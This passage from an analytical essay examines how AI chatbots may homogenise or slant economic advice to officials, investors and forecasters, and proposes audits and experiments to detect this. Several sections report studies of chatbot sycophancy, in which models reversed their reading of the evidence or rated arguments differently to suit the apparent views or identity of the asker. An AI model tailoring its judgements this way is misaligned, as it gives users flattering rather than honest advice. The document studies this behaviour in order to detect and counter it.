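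Programs that use random numbers often start from a fixed number, called a seed, so that other people can reproduce the results. Almost any number will do, but programmers have long liked 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among programs that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 to 92% by May 2026. The share was already rising before ChatGPT, but it rose much faster afterward.

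Burtch also measured how similar the programs in each contest were in wording and general approach. The wording became more alike, especially the names of variables and the routine steps for loading data and drawing charts, but the approaches stayed about as varied as before. In contests where more programs seemed to be AI-written, the approaches were slightly more alike by one measure but not by another.

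Burtch's explanation is that people keep control of the choices they care about and leave the rest to the model. For example, a contestant may tell the chatbot which method to use but not which seed. Contestants also have a strong reason to be original, because they want to win. Burtch expects more convergence in routine work, where nobody gains by being different.

An official's work is often routine in this sense, and economic assumptions are easy to leave unstated. The official may specify the size of the wage rise, the length of the briefing and the minister's concerns, but not how hard employers compete for workers. The chatbot then supplies that assumption, just as it supplies the seed. This choice matters more than the seed, which usually has little effect on a program, because a different assumption about employers can reverse the forecast. Two briefings could differ in structure,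 tone and recommendation and still rely on the same unstated assumption.

### Advice that follows the asker

Models tend towards sycophancy, which means fitting an answer to what the user seems to want. A chatbot may therefore give different people different answers, although the argument so far assumes otherwise. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, by the European campaign group AlgorithmWatch, gives an example. Its researchers wrote a prompt in which a policy analyst had to answer two emails about regulating AI. One came from the office of Saskia Esken, a politician in Germany's centre-left SPD, and the other from the office of Friedrich Merz of the centre-right CDU. Both asked what the evidence "most strongly supports".

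Although both emails asked for an evidence-based reply, the model told Esken's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and Merz's office that it favoured caution about sweeping regulation. It gave both answers with "Medium confidence".

The emails differed in the politicians' stated opinions as well as their names. Esken's office said that it supported strong regulation and worried about powerful companies, while Merz's office said that it worried about the burden on smaller companies. The prompt also told the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. The reversal may therefore have had more to do with the stated opinions than with the names. AlgorithmWatch adds that similar changes often had no such effect in its other tests, so the example shows that such a reversal can happen, but not how often.

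In another test, AlgorithmWatch changed only the source of an argument for nuclear power. A model rated the argument's strength at 0.78 out of 1 when it was attributed to a Swiss economic research institute, and at 0.58 when it was attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model's response described it as "highly implausible" that the foundation would say this. But an argument could just as well be more convincing when it comes from someone who would normally reject it.

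*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) describes a larger follow-up with 2,976 ratings. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol rated a national-security argument about AI policy 0.36 when it was attributed to the anti-war group CODEPINK and 0.64 when it was attributed to the College Republicans. It rated a civil-rights argument nearly the same for both sources, at 0.74 and 0.72. The effect of a source's name therefore depended on the argument, and an official would find it hard to predict. GPT-4o showed only small effects in every comparison, so two ministries using different models could get different assessments of the same document.

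Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, analyse a theoretical model of an AI system whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off its user feels. Such a system shifts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Users who understand this can correct for the shift, but they still learn less because the advice responds less to the facts. Users who underestimate the shift take the system's agreement as evidence for their views, and the views of people with opposite politics move further apart.

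Suppose a minister hopes that a wage rise will eliminate few jobs, and the true loss could be 1%, 2% or 3%. To please the minister, the chatbot answers 1% when the truth is 1% or 2%, and 2% when the truth is 3%. A minister who knows this habit can work out that "2%" means 3%, but cannot tell whether "1%" means 1% or 2%. A minister who doesn't know about it will believe every answer. In Egorov and Sonin's model, the distortion does the most harm when what people want to be true differs from what they already believe. Better-informed users also get more informative and less slanted advice, so a ministry with its own economists should get better advice from the same chatbot than a small charity.

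### Opposite conclusions from the same assumption

In the best experiment so far, talking to a chatbot made people's decisions more alike, even though sycophancy should make advice more varied. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger, or judging a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to a chatbot for a few minutes before deciding, and others decided without one.

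The chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment was clearly sycophantic, since 62% of the points it raised supported the user's initial leaning. Even so, people who started on opposite sides ended up closer together after using it than those who decided alone, by a modest 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the gap to widen. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, it brought people together less, but still left them no further apart than people who decided alone.

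People's answers converged partly because the chatbot gave them useful information. Their accuracy improved slightly on tasks with a correct answer, so some of the convergence was towards correct answers. The participants were members of the public with little at stake, and most of the tasks were not political. A minister who has promised a higher minimum wage in an election may be much less willing to change position.

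Sycophancy can also change the conclusion without changing the assumption. Suppose one minister wants the full wage rise and another wants to stop it. A chatbot could tell the first that 98% of low-paid workers will keep their jobs and earn more, and tell the second that 2% will lose their jobs. The ministers would then have opposite arguments based on the same forecast, and neither would have heard that a moderate rise might cause no job losses. If the chatbot instead forecast job losses of 0.5% to the first minister and 3% to the second, it would be changing the assumption too.

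AlgorithmWatch's emails show that a model can reverse its judgement of the evidence, not just change its emphasis. In both replies, the model still focused on which policy would do more for competition, but the emails had framed the question that way, so the shared assumption may not have come from the model.

Research on personal finance gives better evidence that varied advice can rest on a shared theory. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, found that GPT-5.2 recommended different investments to men and women. About two thirds of the difference came from the different prompts men and women wrote, and the rest from the model responding to the user's gender when the prompts were otherwise identical. Yet following the advice would have moved people's behaviour closer to life cycle theory. More people would have owned a broad mix of shares, and people would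 have held fewer shares as they got older and saved more for emergencies. If millions of people followed such advice, their behaviour would fit the theory better than it does now, even though their recommendations differed.

Sycophancy therefore probably makes advice differ most where users reveal which side they are on, and least where they have no opinion or don't notice that there is a choice. Few ministers have a view on how hard employers compete for workers, but most have one on whether the minimum wage should rise. Their briefings could share an assumption about employers even while the ministers disagree about the wage.

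Sycophancy could even make people within a group act more alike. If restaurant owners all complain to a chatbot about a higher minimum wage, it may tell each of them that cutting staff is a sensible response, while telling union officials that employers can afford the rise. None of these studies tested employers, but if enough owners acted on such advice, a forecast of job losses could come true even if the chatbot told ministers and unions something different.

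## Whether officials and the public act on AI advice

A chatbot's forecast cannot change the economy until somebody acts on it. Governments publish figures on how many officials use chatbots, but almost nothing about what those officials do with the answers. Investors are easier to study because exchanges record every trade, so researchers can check whether trading changes during ChatGPT outages.

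### Chatbots in ministries

The British government built a chatbot called Redbox to help civil servants summarise policy and prepare briefings. According to AlgorithmWatch, it had over 6,000 users in the summer of 2025, who sent 30,000 messages a week, or about five each. By October the government was winding it down, partly because many departments could use Microsoft's Copilot Chat for free. A letter reported in Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid 'strategic changes' to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* confirmed the closure. The trade department had already adapted Redbox for sensitive documents, and according to *From Redbox to Assist* (Chernbumroong, 2026), it has kept its version as DBT Assist.

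Commercial chatbots have replaced Redbox on a larger scale. The Cabinet Office chose Google's Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice arranged ChatGPT for 2,500 staff. The tax authority planned 32,000 Copilot licences for 2025 and 50,000 for 2026, according to journalist Christine Horton's *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout* (2025).

More recent figures come from Japan, where 6,439 officials answered a survey in August and September 2026 about Gennai, the government's own AI system. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足* (2026), reports that 71.7% of those who used it at least weekly were satisfied, and that it saved an estimated 1.83 hours a week per person. That is about two weeks over a working year, close to the saving Computer Weekly reports from a British trial with 20,000 civil servants. These figures don't show whether a chatbot changed a policy, because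 an official can save time either by drafting the same briefing faster or by copying a bad forecast.

Official records also miss some AI use. *Why we need a Scaling State* (Hill, 2026) describes a 2025 survey of 1,265 British civil servants, in which 30% used AI at work. Of those users, 59% (about 18% of all respondents) at least sometimes chose tools their department had not supplied.

The government's public record of the tool, DSIT's *Redbox*, states that Redbox was not integrated with decision-making and advises users to check its output. The claim about integration is formally true, since no rule required ministers to follow Redbox. But an official who pasted its forecast into a briefing would still have brought that forecast into the decision.

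### What ministers have asked

Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often uses chatbots, especially Claude, for one or two hours a day. He gives the chatbot his unsorted thoughts and asks it to structure them and add two or three ideas. Then he thinks about the result and tries again, usually four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom-of-information law, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. The ministry may not count using a chatbot to develop his thoughts as official business. If so, outsiders cannot use the law to examine the chatbot use most likely to influence him.

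New Scientist had more success with a request in Britain, obtaining seven questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT. Most of those that AlgorithmWatch describes are harmless, such as which podcasts he should appear on, but in one he asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI. Answering that requires a causal claim about the economy, and the answer could have steered him towards training, subsidies or lighter regulation. The list does not show whether it did. The government rejected later requests for longer lists as "vexatious".

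The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has described trying an AI tool on the law for the "active pension", a tax break for people who work past retirement age. He was astonished by what the tool offered, including particular wording. The effect of such a law depends on how many older people will work longer to keep more of their pay, so an assumption about their behaviour would matter a great deal. But Merz gave no details of the tool, and trying it does not mean that any of its suggestions reached the law.

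### The tariff formula

In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs on imports from most of the world. Observers worked out that the higher rates followed a simple formula:

tariff = ½ × (imports from the country − exports to it) ÷ imports from it

If the United States buys $10 billion of goods from a country and sells it $4 billion, the deficit is 60% of imports and the tariff is half that, 30%. A poor country that sells Americans $500 million of clothes and buys only $50 million of their goods faces a 45% tariff, even though its trade hardly matters to the American economy.

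The US Trade Representative's office published a more elaborate equation, which also divided the deficit by the responsiveness of imports to their price and by the share of a tariff that importers pass on in prices. It set the first at 4 and the second at 0.25, which multiply to 1, so they cancel out. The office did not mention chatbots and presented the result as the tariff that would balance trade with each country, assuming that lasting deficits come from trade barriers.

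AlgorithmWatch reports that several chatbots, when asked how to solve trade deficits, give much the same formula as the one used for Trump's tariffs, although they warn that it is extremely simplistic and risky. It calls their influence on the tariffs "admittedly unprovable". The resemblance is weak evidence of influence because anyone who wants a tariff that grows with the deficit is likely to try dividing the deficit by imports, with or without a chatbot, and Trump had been complaining about trade deficits for decades.

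A peculiarity shared by the chatbots' answers and the official tables, such as the same arithmetic mistake, would be stronger evidence that the formula came from a chatbot. Chat logs or early drafts of the calculation could settle the question. Even if an official did get the formula from a chatbot, they would have ignored the chatbot's warnings about it, so the decision would have depended on what the official wanted to hear as well as on the advice.

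### Conversations that change minds

Experiments can establish influence more directly, because the researcher decides who talks to a chatbot. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites several in which language models shifted people's opinions through conversation, search results or help with writing. In one of these, by Costello and colleagues (2024), a conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. But it is often easier to find conclusive evidence about whether a conspiracy happened than about what a minimum wage does.

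In the closest experiment on economic choices, by Conlon and Schwardmann, a chatbot brought people's decisions modestly closer together. Participants decided right after the conversation, so it is unknown what they would have decided a month later. The American judges who took an economics course seem to have changed their decisions for years, but they had two weeks of lectures and worked with the ideas afterwards. Wildberger spends hours a day with a chatbot, which may be more like that course than a single conversation, though nobody has tested this.

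### Trading when ChatGPT fails

*Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examines eight ChatGPT outages during American trading hours between February and August 2023. The outages lasted about two hours on average, and trading volume was roughly 10% below its usual level, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the researchers' university. Investors do not choose when ChatGPT breaks down, so the drop probably means that some of them were relying on it.

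Trading volume fell about 30 minutes into an outage rather than immediately, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information and not to place orders. The decline was larger for companies with fresh news and for professional investors. Still, a 10% drop is surprisingly large for a product that was less than a year old, and with only eight outages, a couple of unusually quiet afternoons could affect the average.

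Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, studied 21 outages from 2023 and 2024 and found a smaller drop. For 2,340 shares that small investors often trade, she compared each five-minute interval of an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Small investors' trading volume was 5.6% lower during outages. Share prices also moved together less, with the strongest common pattern in price changes accounting for 11.4% of the variation across the market during outages, compared with 17.0% normally.

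Her explanation is that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike, so they buy and sell the same things at the same time. She also finds more disagreement among investors during outages, but she infers this from unusual trading volume rather than asking investors what they believed. The price evidence is more persuasive, although another possible explanation is that ChatGPT encourages more people to trade on the day's main news, even if it gives them different advice. Her data contain neither prompts nor individual accounts, so she cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

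Researchers can solve part of this problem if they know which way an AI system leans. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes a study that compared trades with "AI sentiment", an AI-based reading of information about companies. Small investors' trades began to match it almost immediately after ChatGPT's release and matched it less closely during outages. This is better evidence that people act on the model's output, because it concerns the direction of their trades and not just the number.

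When small investors sold heavily while ChatGPT was working, prices kept falling for several minutes and then reversed over the next few days, which suggests that the investors had overreacted. If a chatbot had told them that a share was overpriced, their selling would have seemed to confirm this for a quarter of an hour. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that trading with ChatGPT's help made prices more informative in the long run.

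Language models can improve markets while also making traders' mistakes more alike. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* found that prices took in information more slowly during language model outages, which fits the view that these tools help markets. But in the paper's theoretical model, markets improve only up to a point as more traders adopt language models, because of the shared mistakes. Grossman had given a similar warning about portfolio insurance.

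Investors also have a stronger reason than officials to act on good advice. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned risk-adjusted returns 3 to 5 percentage points a year higher than those that did not.

Studies of AI outages can miss influence that people have already built into their tools. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, studied automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records both trades and the release of new trading programs. On the day of an eight-hour AI outage, the number of traders releasing new programs fell by about a third, but programs already in use kept trading as before. Similarly, if a chatbot put a 2% job loss into the ministry's spreadsheet last year, the spreadsheet will still forecast 2% while the chatbot is down. A researcher who looked only at briefings written during the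 outage would conclude that the chatbot had no influence.

### Spiro's three studies of forecasters

Forecasting websites resemble policymaking more than share trading does, because their users state what they think will happen. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) studied whether language models make the same mistakes as each other, and whether people have started to copy those mistakes. It used Metaculus, a website that combines people's estimates of the probability of events into a community forecast.

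In his first study, Spiro gave 568 yes-or-no questions, settled between 2019 and 2025, to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are all much older than today's models. He scored them by the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so a perfect forecaster gets 0 and one who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The models scored between 0.161 and 0.183, while the community scored 0.084. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers they had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models are practically "a single oracle with noise".

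The 0.77 correlation is much weaker evidence of shared information or bias than it looks, because Spiro calculates each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose two people independently answer every question with a random number between 0% and 100%, and half the answers turn out to be yes. Both will guess too low whenever the answer is yes and too high whenever it is no, so their errors will have a correlation of 0.75 even though they share no information or bias.

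Spiro contrasts his figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. The comparison is valid only if the earlier researchers measured errors the same way on similar questions. A fairer test would compare the models with equally accurate people on the same 568 questions. All three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, but this could happen if most questions ended in no and the models answered close to 50% when unsure.

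The second study asked whether the community moved towards the models after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Spiro found 179 questions that were open both before and after, and compared the last community forecast before that November with the first one after 1 February 2023. The forecasts had moved in the models' direction, with a correlation of 0.20. But people and models could both have been moving towards the truth, so he estimated the two influences together:

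change in forecast = −0.015 + 0.061 × (outcome − old forecast) + 0.023 × (models' forecast − old forecast)

Suppose the community had put an event at 40%, the models put it at 70%, and it happened. The equation predicts that the community's forecast would rise to about 43%. The outcome adds 3.7 points, the models' forecast adds 0.7, and the constant subtracts 1.5. The models' contribution can't be distinguished from zero, since the data are compatible with anything from −0.8 to 2.2 points in this example.

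The models may still have had an influence that the study was too small to detect. If their true effect were the 0.023 that Spiro estimated, a study of this size would have detected it only 23% of the time. He suggests that about 500 questions would raise the chance to 80%, but it would take about 1,300, because uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions.

Timing would still be a problem with more questions, because in February 2023 people had been able to use ChatGPT for two months and the models in the study did not exist yet. Spiro also points out that a few people copying a chatbot would hardly move a community forecast based on the median, and that Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled. An overworked official may be easier to influence than these forecasters.

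In the third study, Spiro sorted questions by topic and compared the average errors of models and people. A positive figure means that they overestimated the chance of yes, in percentage points:

| Topic | Models | People before ChatGPT | People after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | +7.9 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Geopolitics | +7.4 | +6.8 | −6.5 |
| Health | +12.1 | −1.6 | +16.8 |
| Society | +16.7 | +13.3 | +2.7 |
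| Technology | +24.9 | +25.0 | −8.1 |

Before ChatGPT, the pattern of people's errors across topics correlated at 0.87 with the models' pattern. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, the opposite of what one would expect if people had been copying the models. Spiro interprets this to mean that the models had learned their biases from human writing.

This is plausible, but the table cannot establish it. The technology figures for people are based on 16 questions before ChatGPT and 8 after. If several technologies that everyone expected arrived late, people and models would both look too optimistic, even if neither had learned from the other. The later questions had different surprises, so the resemblance could have vanished by chance. Spiro's own test found the change was not statistically significant. In economics, the topic closest to the ministry's work, people showed almost no bias before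 ChatGPT, so the models had almost none to inherit.

### From users to training data and back

If models do learn people's mistakes, they could also make those mistakes harder to correct. Qiu and colleagues call this the lock-in hypothesis. People's beliefs enter the training data, the model repeats them to other people, and those people write text that helps train the next model.

In their mathematical version, each person repeatedly measures some quantity, such as the job losses from a wage rise, and tells the model what they currently believe. The model combines all these beliefs and announces the result. Each person treats the announcement as independent evidence, although it includes their own earlier opinion, so they count that opinion twice. They become more confident, and the model passes their confidence on to everyone else. This gets out of hand when

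number of people × model's trust in each person × each person's trust in the model > 1

With 100 people and both kinds of trust at 0.1, where 1 means full trust, the left side is exactly 1. Above 1, recycled confidence multiplies each round while new measurements only add to what people know, so new evidence soon stops changing people's estimates and everyone becomes certain of a wrong figure.

"Wrong" here can mean very slightly wrong. In this model, people's measurements are correct on average, so if thousands take part, the figure they settle on should be close to the truth. The danger is greater when most people start with the same mistake, a case the model does not cover.

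Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 people, all played by GPT-4.1-Nano, who consulted an "authority" played by the same model. The authority had read all their opinions. On each of four topics, the simulated people's views converged near one end of the scale. On population decline, for example, some who had worried that a shrinking workforce would harm innovation came to think that a well-managed decline would benefit future generations. But the simulated people received no new evidence and were told how much to trust the authority, so the simulation shows what the loop could do to people in those conditions. Real people also get evidence from colleagues, the news and experiences such as losing a job.

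Qiu and colleagues studied WildChat, a collection of conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models over a year. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. They measured diversity by the typical size of the smallest branch containing two concepts picked at random. Their main test used only concepts from morality, politics and religion.

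Over the year, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. The trend bent downwards each of the three times the site switched to an updated model, though one of these bends was unclear on some other measures. Among the most active 1% of users, updates were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

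These drops could have causes other than a loop. If an updated model gives fuller answers, users may ask fewer follow-up questions about politics, which would make their messages less varied even if the model had learned nothing from anyone. If an update makes the model better at programming, that could also change what people use it for. Following the same users over time rules out the effect of newcomers, but not the effect of existing users changing their habits. Qiu and colleagues say they "aren't yet certain why there are such drops".

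The training dates make the full loop less plausible for two of the three updates. Both were versions of GPT-3.5, and OpenAI listed September 2021 as the end of their training data, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Their pretraining is therefore very unlikely to have included text influenced by ChatGPT, although later training on users' conversations or ratings could still have completed the loop. To test this, a developer could train two versions of an update, one with recent user data and one without, and randomly assign users to them. If diversity fell equally in both groups, the loop would not be the cause.

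Diversity of concepts is also a poor measure of belief. A restaurant owner who thinks the minimum wage is ruinous and a union official who thinks it is too low will both mention wages, jobs and prices. Their messages to ChatGPT would look alike from the start, even if they still disagreed after a year of using it.

Developers train models on what people write, and experiments show that models can change people's minds, but nobody has yet traced a single economic belief from people's writing into a model and back to people. There is fairly good evidence that investors act on a model's output, since their trades change within an hour of a chatbot outage. There is also good evidence that officials use models, but only anecdotes about whether the models influence them. None of these studies observed whether employers who had asked a chatbot about a higher minimum wage went on to cut staff.

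## How to detect and counter the effect

Researchers could use existing methods to trace an economic assumption through most of the steps from a language model to employers' payrolls. They would need separate measurements of the assumption, its influence on decisions, and the economy's response.

### Auditing what a model assumes

Ordinary tests measure how often a model is right, which can hide a bias towards one economic view. Suppose two chatbots each predict the results of 200 studies of labour policy, half of which fit market-oriented expectations and half intervention-oriented ones. Both get 160 right, an accuracy of 80%. The first chatbot's 40 mistakes are split evenly between the two directions, but 35 of the second's favour intervention, such as predicting that a wage rise caused no job losses when it did. An official who relied on the second chatbot would regularly underestimate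 job losses.

Lee and colleagues use a score that catches this:

directional bias = 100 × (mistakes towards intervention − mistakes towards the market) ÷ all mistakes

The first chatbot scores 0 and the second scores 75. An auditor should also vary the wording of the questions, in case the lean comes from one phrasing. When Lee and colleagues tried five versions of their prompt on 16 models, the models were more accurate on intervention-oriented findings every time. The average gap stayed between 7.4 and 9.6 percentage points for closed models and between 13.1 and 14.6 for open ones.

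This kind of audit cannot show whether a model is repeating a study or working out the answer. Lee and colleagues leave that question for later research. An auditor could test this with invented cases, such as one town where forty cafés and shops compete for the same staff and another where a single warehouse employs most low-paid workers. A chatbot that applies economic theory should forecast larger job losses in the first town. If it forecasts 2% for both, it is probably repeating the usual figure.

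A model's written answers may also differ from its multiple-choice answers. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) compares two ways of giving models the Political Compass, a 62-question political quiz. In one, the model picks an option. In the other, it first writes an answer, in which it can hedge or reinterpret the statement, and a further step converts the text into one of the quiz's options. Officials mostly ask open questions, so an audit that uses only multiple choice could miss the lean they encounter.

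But the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produced its answer. Buchanan and Foster tested four small models for position bias, the tendency to prefer an option because of its place in a list. Asking the models to explain their reasoning before choosing between investments made the bias stronger in all four and reversed its direction in one. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the explanations may rationalise the bias. An auditor should therefore change details that ought not to matter, such as the order of the options, and check whether the model changes its answer and gives new reasons for it.

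### Measuring influence on decisions

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how far a company can change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm:

P = the largest value, over all actions f, of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is what a person does now, z_f(u) is what the same person would do if the company took action f, and dist is the difference between the two. E is the average over random outcomes.

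Suppose a developer could change its chatbot's usual forecast of job losses from 2% to 0.5%. Four officials currently write 2%, 2%, 2% and 1% in their briefings. After the change, the first two would write 0.5%, while the other two would keep their figures because they rely on their own economists. The average change would be (1.5 + 1.5 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4, or 0.75 percentage points. Some other action might move the officials further, so the developer's performative power is at least 0.75 percentage points.

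Any action researchers test gives a minimum in this way. They do not need to know the company's aims, its prices or how many rivals it has. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the field, adds that the measure works for both judging what a company could do and investigating what it has already done.

In Hardt and colleagues' theoretical model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and two companies that offer perfect substitutes can have none. People in the model can leave for a company that treats them better. Competition gives less protection to officials who use chatbots for policy advice, because they can escape a misleading forecast only by noticing that it is misleading and finding a chatbot that gives a different one.

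Two years later, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this power in online search, in a paper named after MacKenzie's *An Engine, Not a Camera*. The background was the European Commission's 2017 decision to fine Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. The researchers could not change Google's algorithm, so they wrote a browser extension that rearranged the results on the user's screen, choosing an arrangement at random for each search. More than 80 people used it for five months and made about 57,000 searches.

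When the extension moved the top Google result down one place, that result lost 42% of its clicks on average. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half, and moving it down and adding advertisements or shopping boxes reduced them by 66%. The pages themselves had not changed, so people's settled preferences cannot explain the difference. But a click is a small decision, and people may resist the influence of ranking more when a choice matters to them.

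A similar experiment could measure influence on policy. Officials who agreed to take part would use a chatbot that varied how it introduced certain topics. When they asked about the minimum wage, some would first read an explanation in which employers compete hard for workers, others one in which employers have power over pay, and the rest would get the usual answer. All versions would cite the same studies, so nobody would receive false information. The researchers would then record the forecast of job losses in the officials' drafts, any mention of employers' power, the recommendation, and what remained in the version the minister read.

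The search experiment could pick a new arrangement for every search, but an official who reads about employers' power will remember it the next day, so each official should stay with one version. If the figures in officials' briefings have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the researchers would need about 63 officials in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference. Colleagues also read each other's drafts, so it would be safer to assign whole teams to the same version. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.1 between teammates' figures, each group would need about 120 officials.

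A large government could feasibly study how a chatbot influences its officials. The main weakness is that officials who know they are in a study may check the chatbot's advice more carefully than usual, which would make its influence look smaller. It would be safest to start with practice briefings, since real ones could affect what people earn.

### Telling a confirmed assumption from a correct one

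Suppose chatbots forecast that a 10% rise in the minimum wage will eliminate 2% of low-paid jobs, and after the next rise 2% disappear. To find out why, researchers need to know what happened after similar rises before the advice spread, and they need to compare employers who follow chatbots with employers who ignore them:

| Explanation | Jobs lost before the advice spread | Jobs lost now, employers who ignore chatbots | Jobs lost now, employers who follow chatbots |
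|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast was right all along | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| The advice made it come true | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Something else changed | 1% | 2% | 2% |

Fybish and Susnjak call the case in the last row an exogenous shift, meaning that something other than the model, such as a recession, changed the data.

Real data would be harder to interpret, because employers who consult chatbots may also be keener on self-service tills and so cut more jobs whatever the chatbot said. Random assignment would solve this, but sending some employers a gloomier forecast could lead them to lay people off. As with ministries, a model update would be a better test, provided researchers have already recorded which employers use which chatbot. Chatbot outages would be less useful because they are too short to affect most staffing decisions.

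Even the middle row would show only that the forecast had come true, not that the assumption behind it had. To test whether employers compete hard for workers, researchers would need to know how many workers leave when another employer nearby offers slightly higher pay. If few leave, employers still have power over pay, whatever has happened to the number of jobs.

### Making the assumption visible

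Some self-fulfilling effects don't need a remedy. If financial advice leads more people to save for emergencies, few would want to prevent that. Fybish and Susnjak describe a dispute over whether modellers should welcome useful effects or try to cancel out all effects. They summarise the work of the philosopher Khosrowi, who rejects both policies. He argues that welcoming the effects can let a modeller's values damage the model's credibility, while cancelling them can lose benefits. For a minimum wage forecast, a modest aim would be to make sure the official knows there is a choice about how to handle the effect.

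The simplest way to counter the effect is for the chatbot to state its assumption and say when that assumption fails. It could add to its forecast that the 2% figure depends on employers competing hard for workers, and is probably too high where a few employers dominate. It could then suggest counting how many employers in the area advertise for low-paid staff. This would give the official something to check, whereas people would soon start skipping a general warning that all forecasts depend on assumptions.

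Egorov and Sonin's theory gives some reason to expect that stating the assumption would help, since users who understand a slant can partly correct for it. The proposed experiment could test whether busy officials would do so. The stated assumption may not be the one that produced the forecast, as with the explanations in Buchanan and Foster's test, so developers would need to check that changing the assumption changes the forecast.

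A chatbot could go further and present rival frameworks, with one forecast that assumes employers compete for workers, another that assumes they have the power to set wages, and the local facts needed to choose between them. This would take longer to read, and a minister could pick the more convenient forecast. It is still better than pasting a single contrary study into the prompt, which did not reliably correct the models that Lee and colleagues tested.

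To avoid false balance, a chatbot should offer a second framework only when it leads to a different forecast and the evidence has not already settled the matter. If a government proposed a minimum wage far above what most workers earn, for example, nearly every economist would expect heavy job losses, and giving equal space to the opposite view would mislead users. Adding a second framework under these conditions would not make most answers longer, since the two sides disagreed on only about a tenth of Lee and colleagues' findings.

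Developers could also train models to give a range of reasonable answers. Raters who reward a confident "2%" teach the model to give one figure even when good studies range from 0% to 3%. They could instead reward it for reporting the whole range. Developers could also train the model to give different users different defensible figures. This would preserve some variety between governments, which helps economists learn, but officials wouldn't know that their figure had been chosen at random. Reporting the range to everyone seems fairer, although people may still copy the middle of it.

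### Why a second chatbot may add little

An official who doubts ChatGPT's forecast can ask Claude, but the value of a second opinion depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each chatbot is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. But if, when one is wrong, the other is also wrong four times out of five, then both are right on 76% of questions and both wrong on 16%. In that case, when they agree, they are right only 83% of the time, which is little better than the 80% from asking one chatbot.

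Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement because it shows that there is a choice of assumptions. But models trained on the same textbooks may well make the same assumptions about employers, so a specialist in the local labour market or a set of payroll records would be a better check than another chatbot.

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) studied when several models trained on the same data can avoid failing together. Some mistakes come from chance in the training process, such as the random numbers an algorithm starts from. If one run has a 20% chance of such a mistake on a given case, five independent runs will all make it only 0.03% of the time. Other mistakes come from gaps in the data, and rerunning the training does little to prevent them. The results are mathematical and concern systems that sort cases into two categories, not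 language models, but the distinction between the two kinds of mistake carries over.

If one study in a hundred covers towns with a single large employer, and a developer trains five models on the same 100 randomly chosen studies, there is a 37% chance that none of those studies covers such a town. All five models may then be wrong about these towns. With 200 studies the chance falls to 13%, and with 500 it is below 1%. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no training method can replace this extra data.

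Their positive result is that reruns help when the learning method is replicable, meaning that it usually produces exactly the same model from different samples of data if the random numbers stay the same. Since changing the data hardly affects the result, most of the remaining mistakes must come from the random numbers, and new random numbers can remove them.

For economic advice, gaps in the data are probably the larger problem, since the big developers all train on much of the same public writing. Filling them would mean paying for new studies of neglected places, which costs far more than running a model again.

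### Warning the model about feedback

A developer or an official could also tell the model that forecasts can change what they predict. Park (2026) tested a version of this in *Reflexivity as Prompt*, using the investor George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which holds that share prices affect the companies they are supposed to measure. A high share price, for example, makes it cheaper for a company to raise money.

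GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro predicted whether the American stock market would rise or fall in each of 144 months around the dot-com bubble and the financial crisis of 2008. Park removed the dates and rescaled the prices so that the models could not easily recall what had happened. All the prompts described the typical stages of a boom and bust, and some also explained the feedback behind them. The table compares prompts with prices and company earnings alone to prompts that added the full theory:

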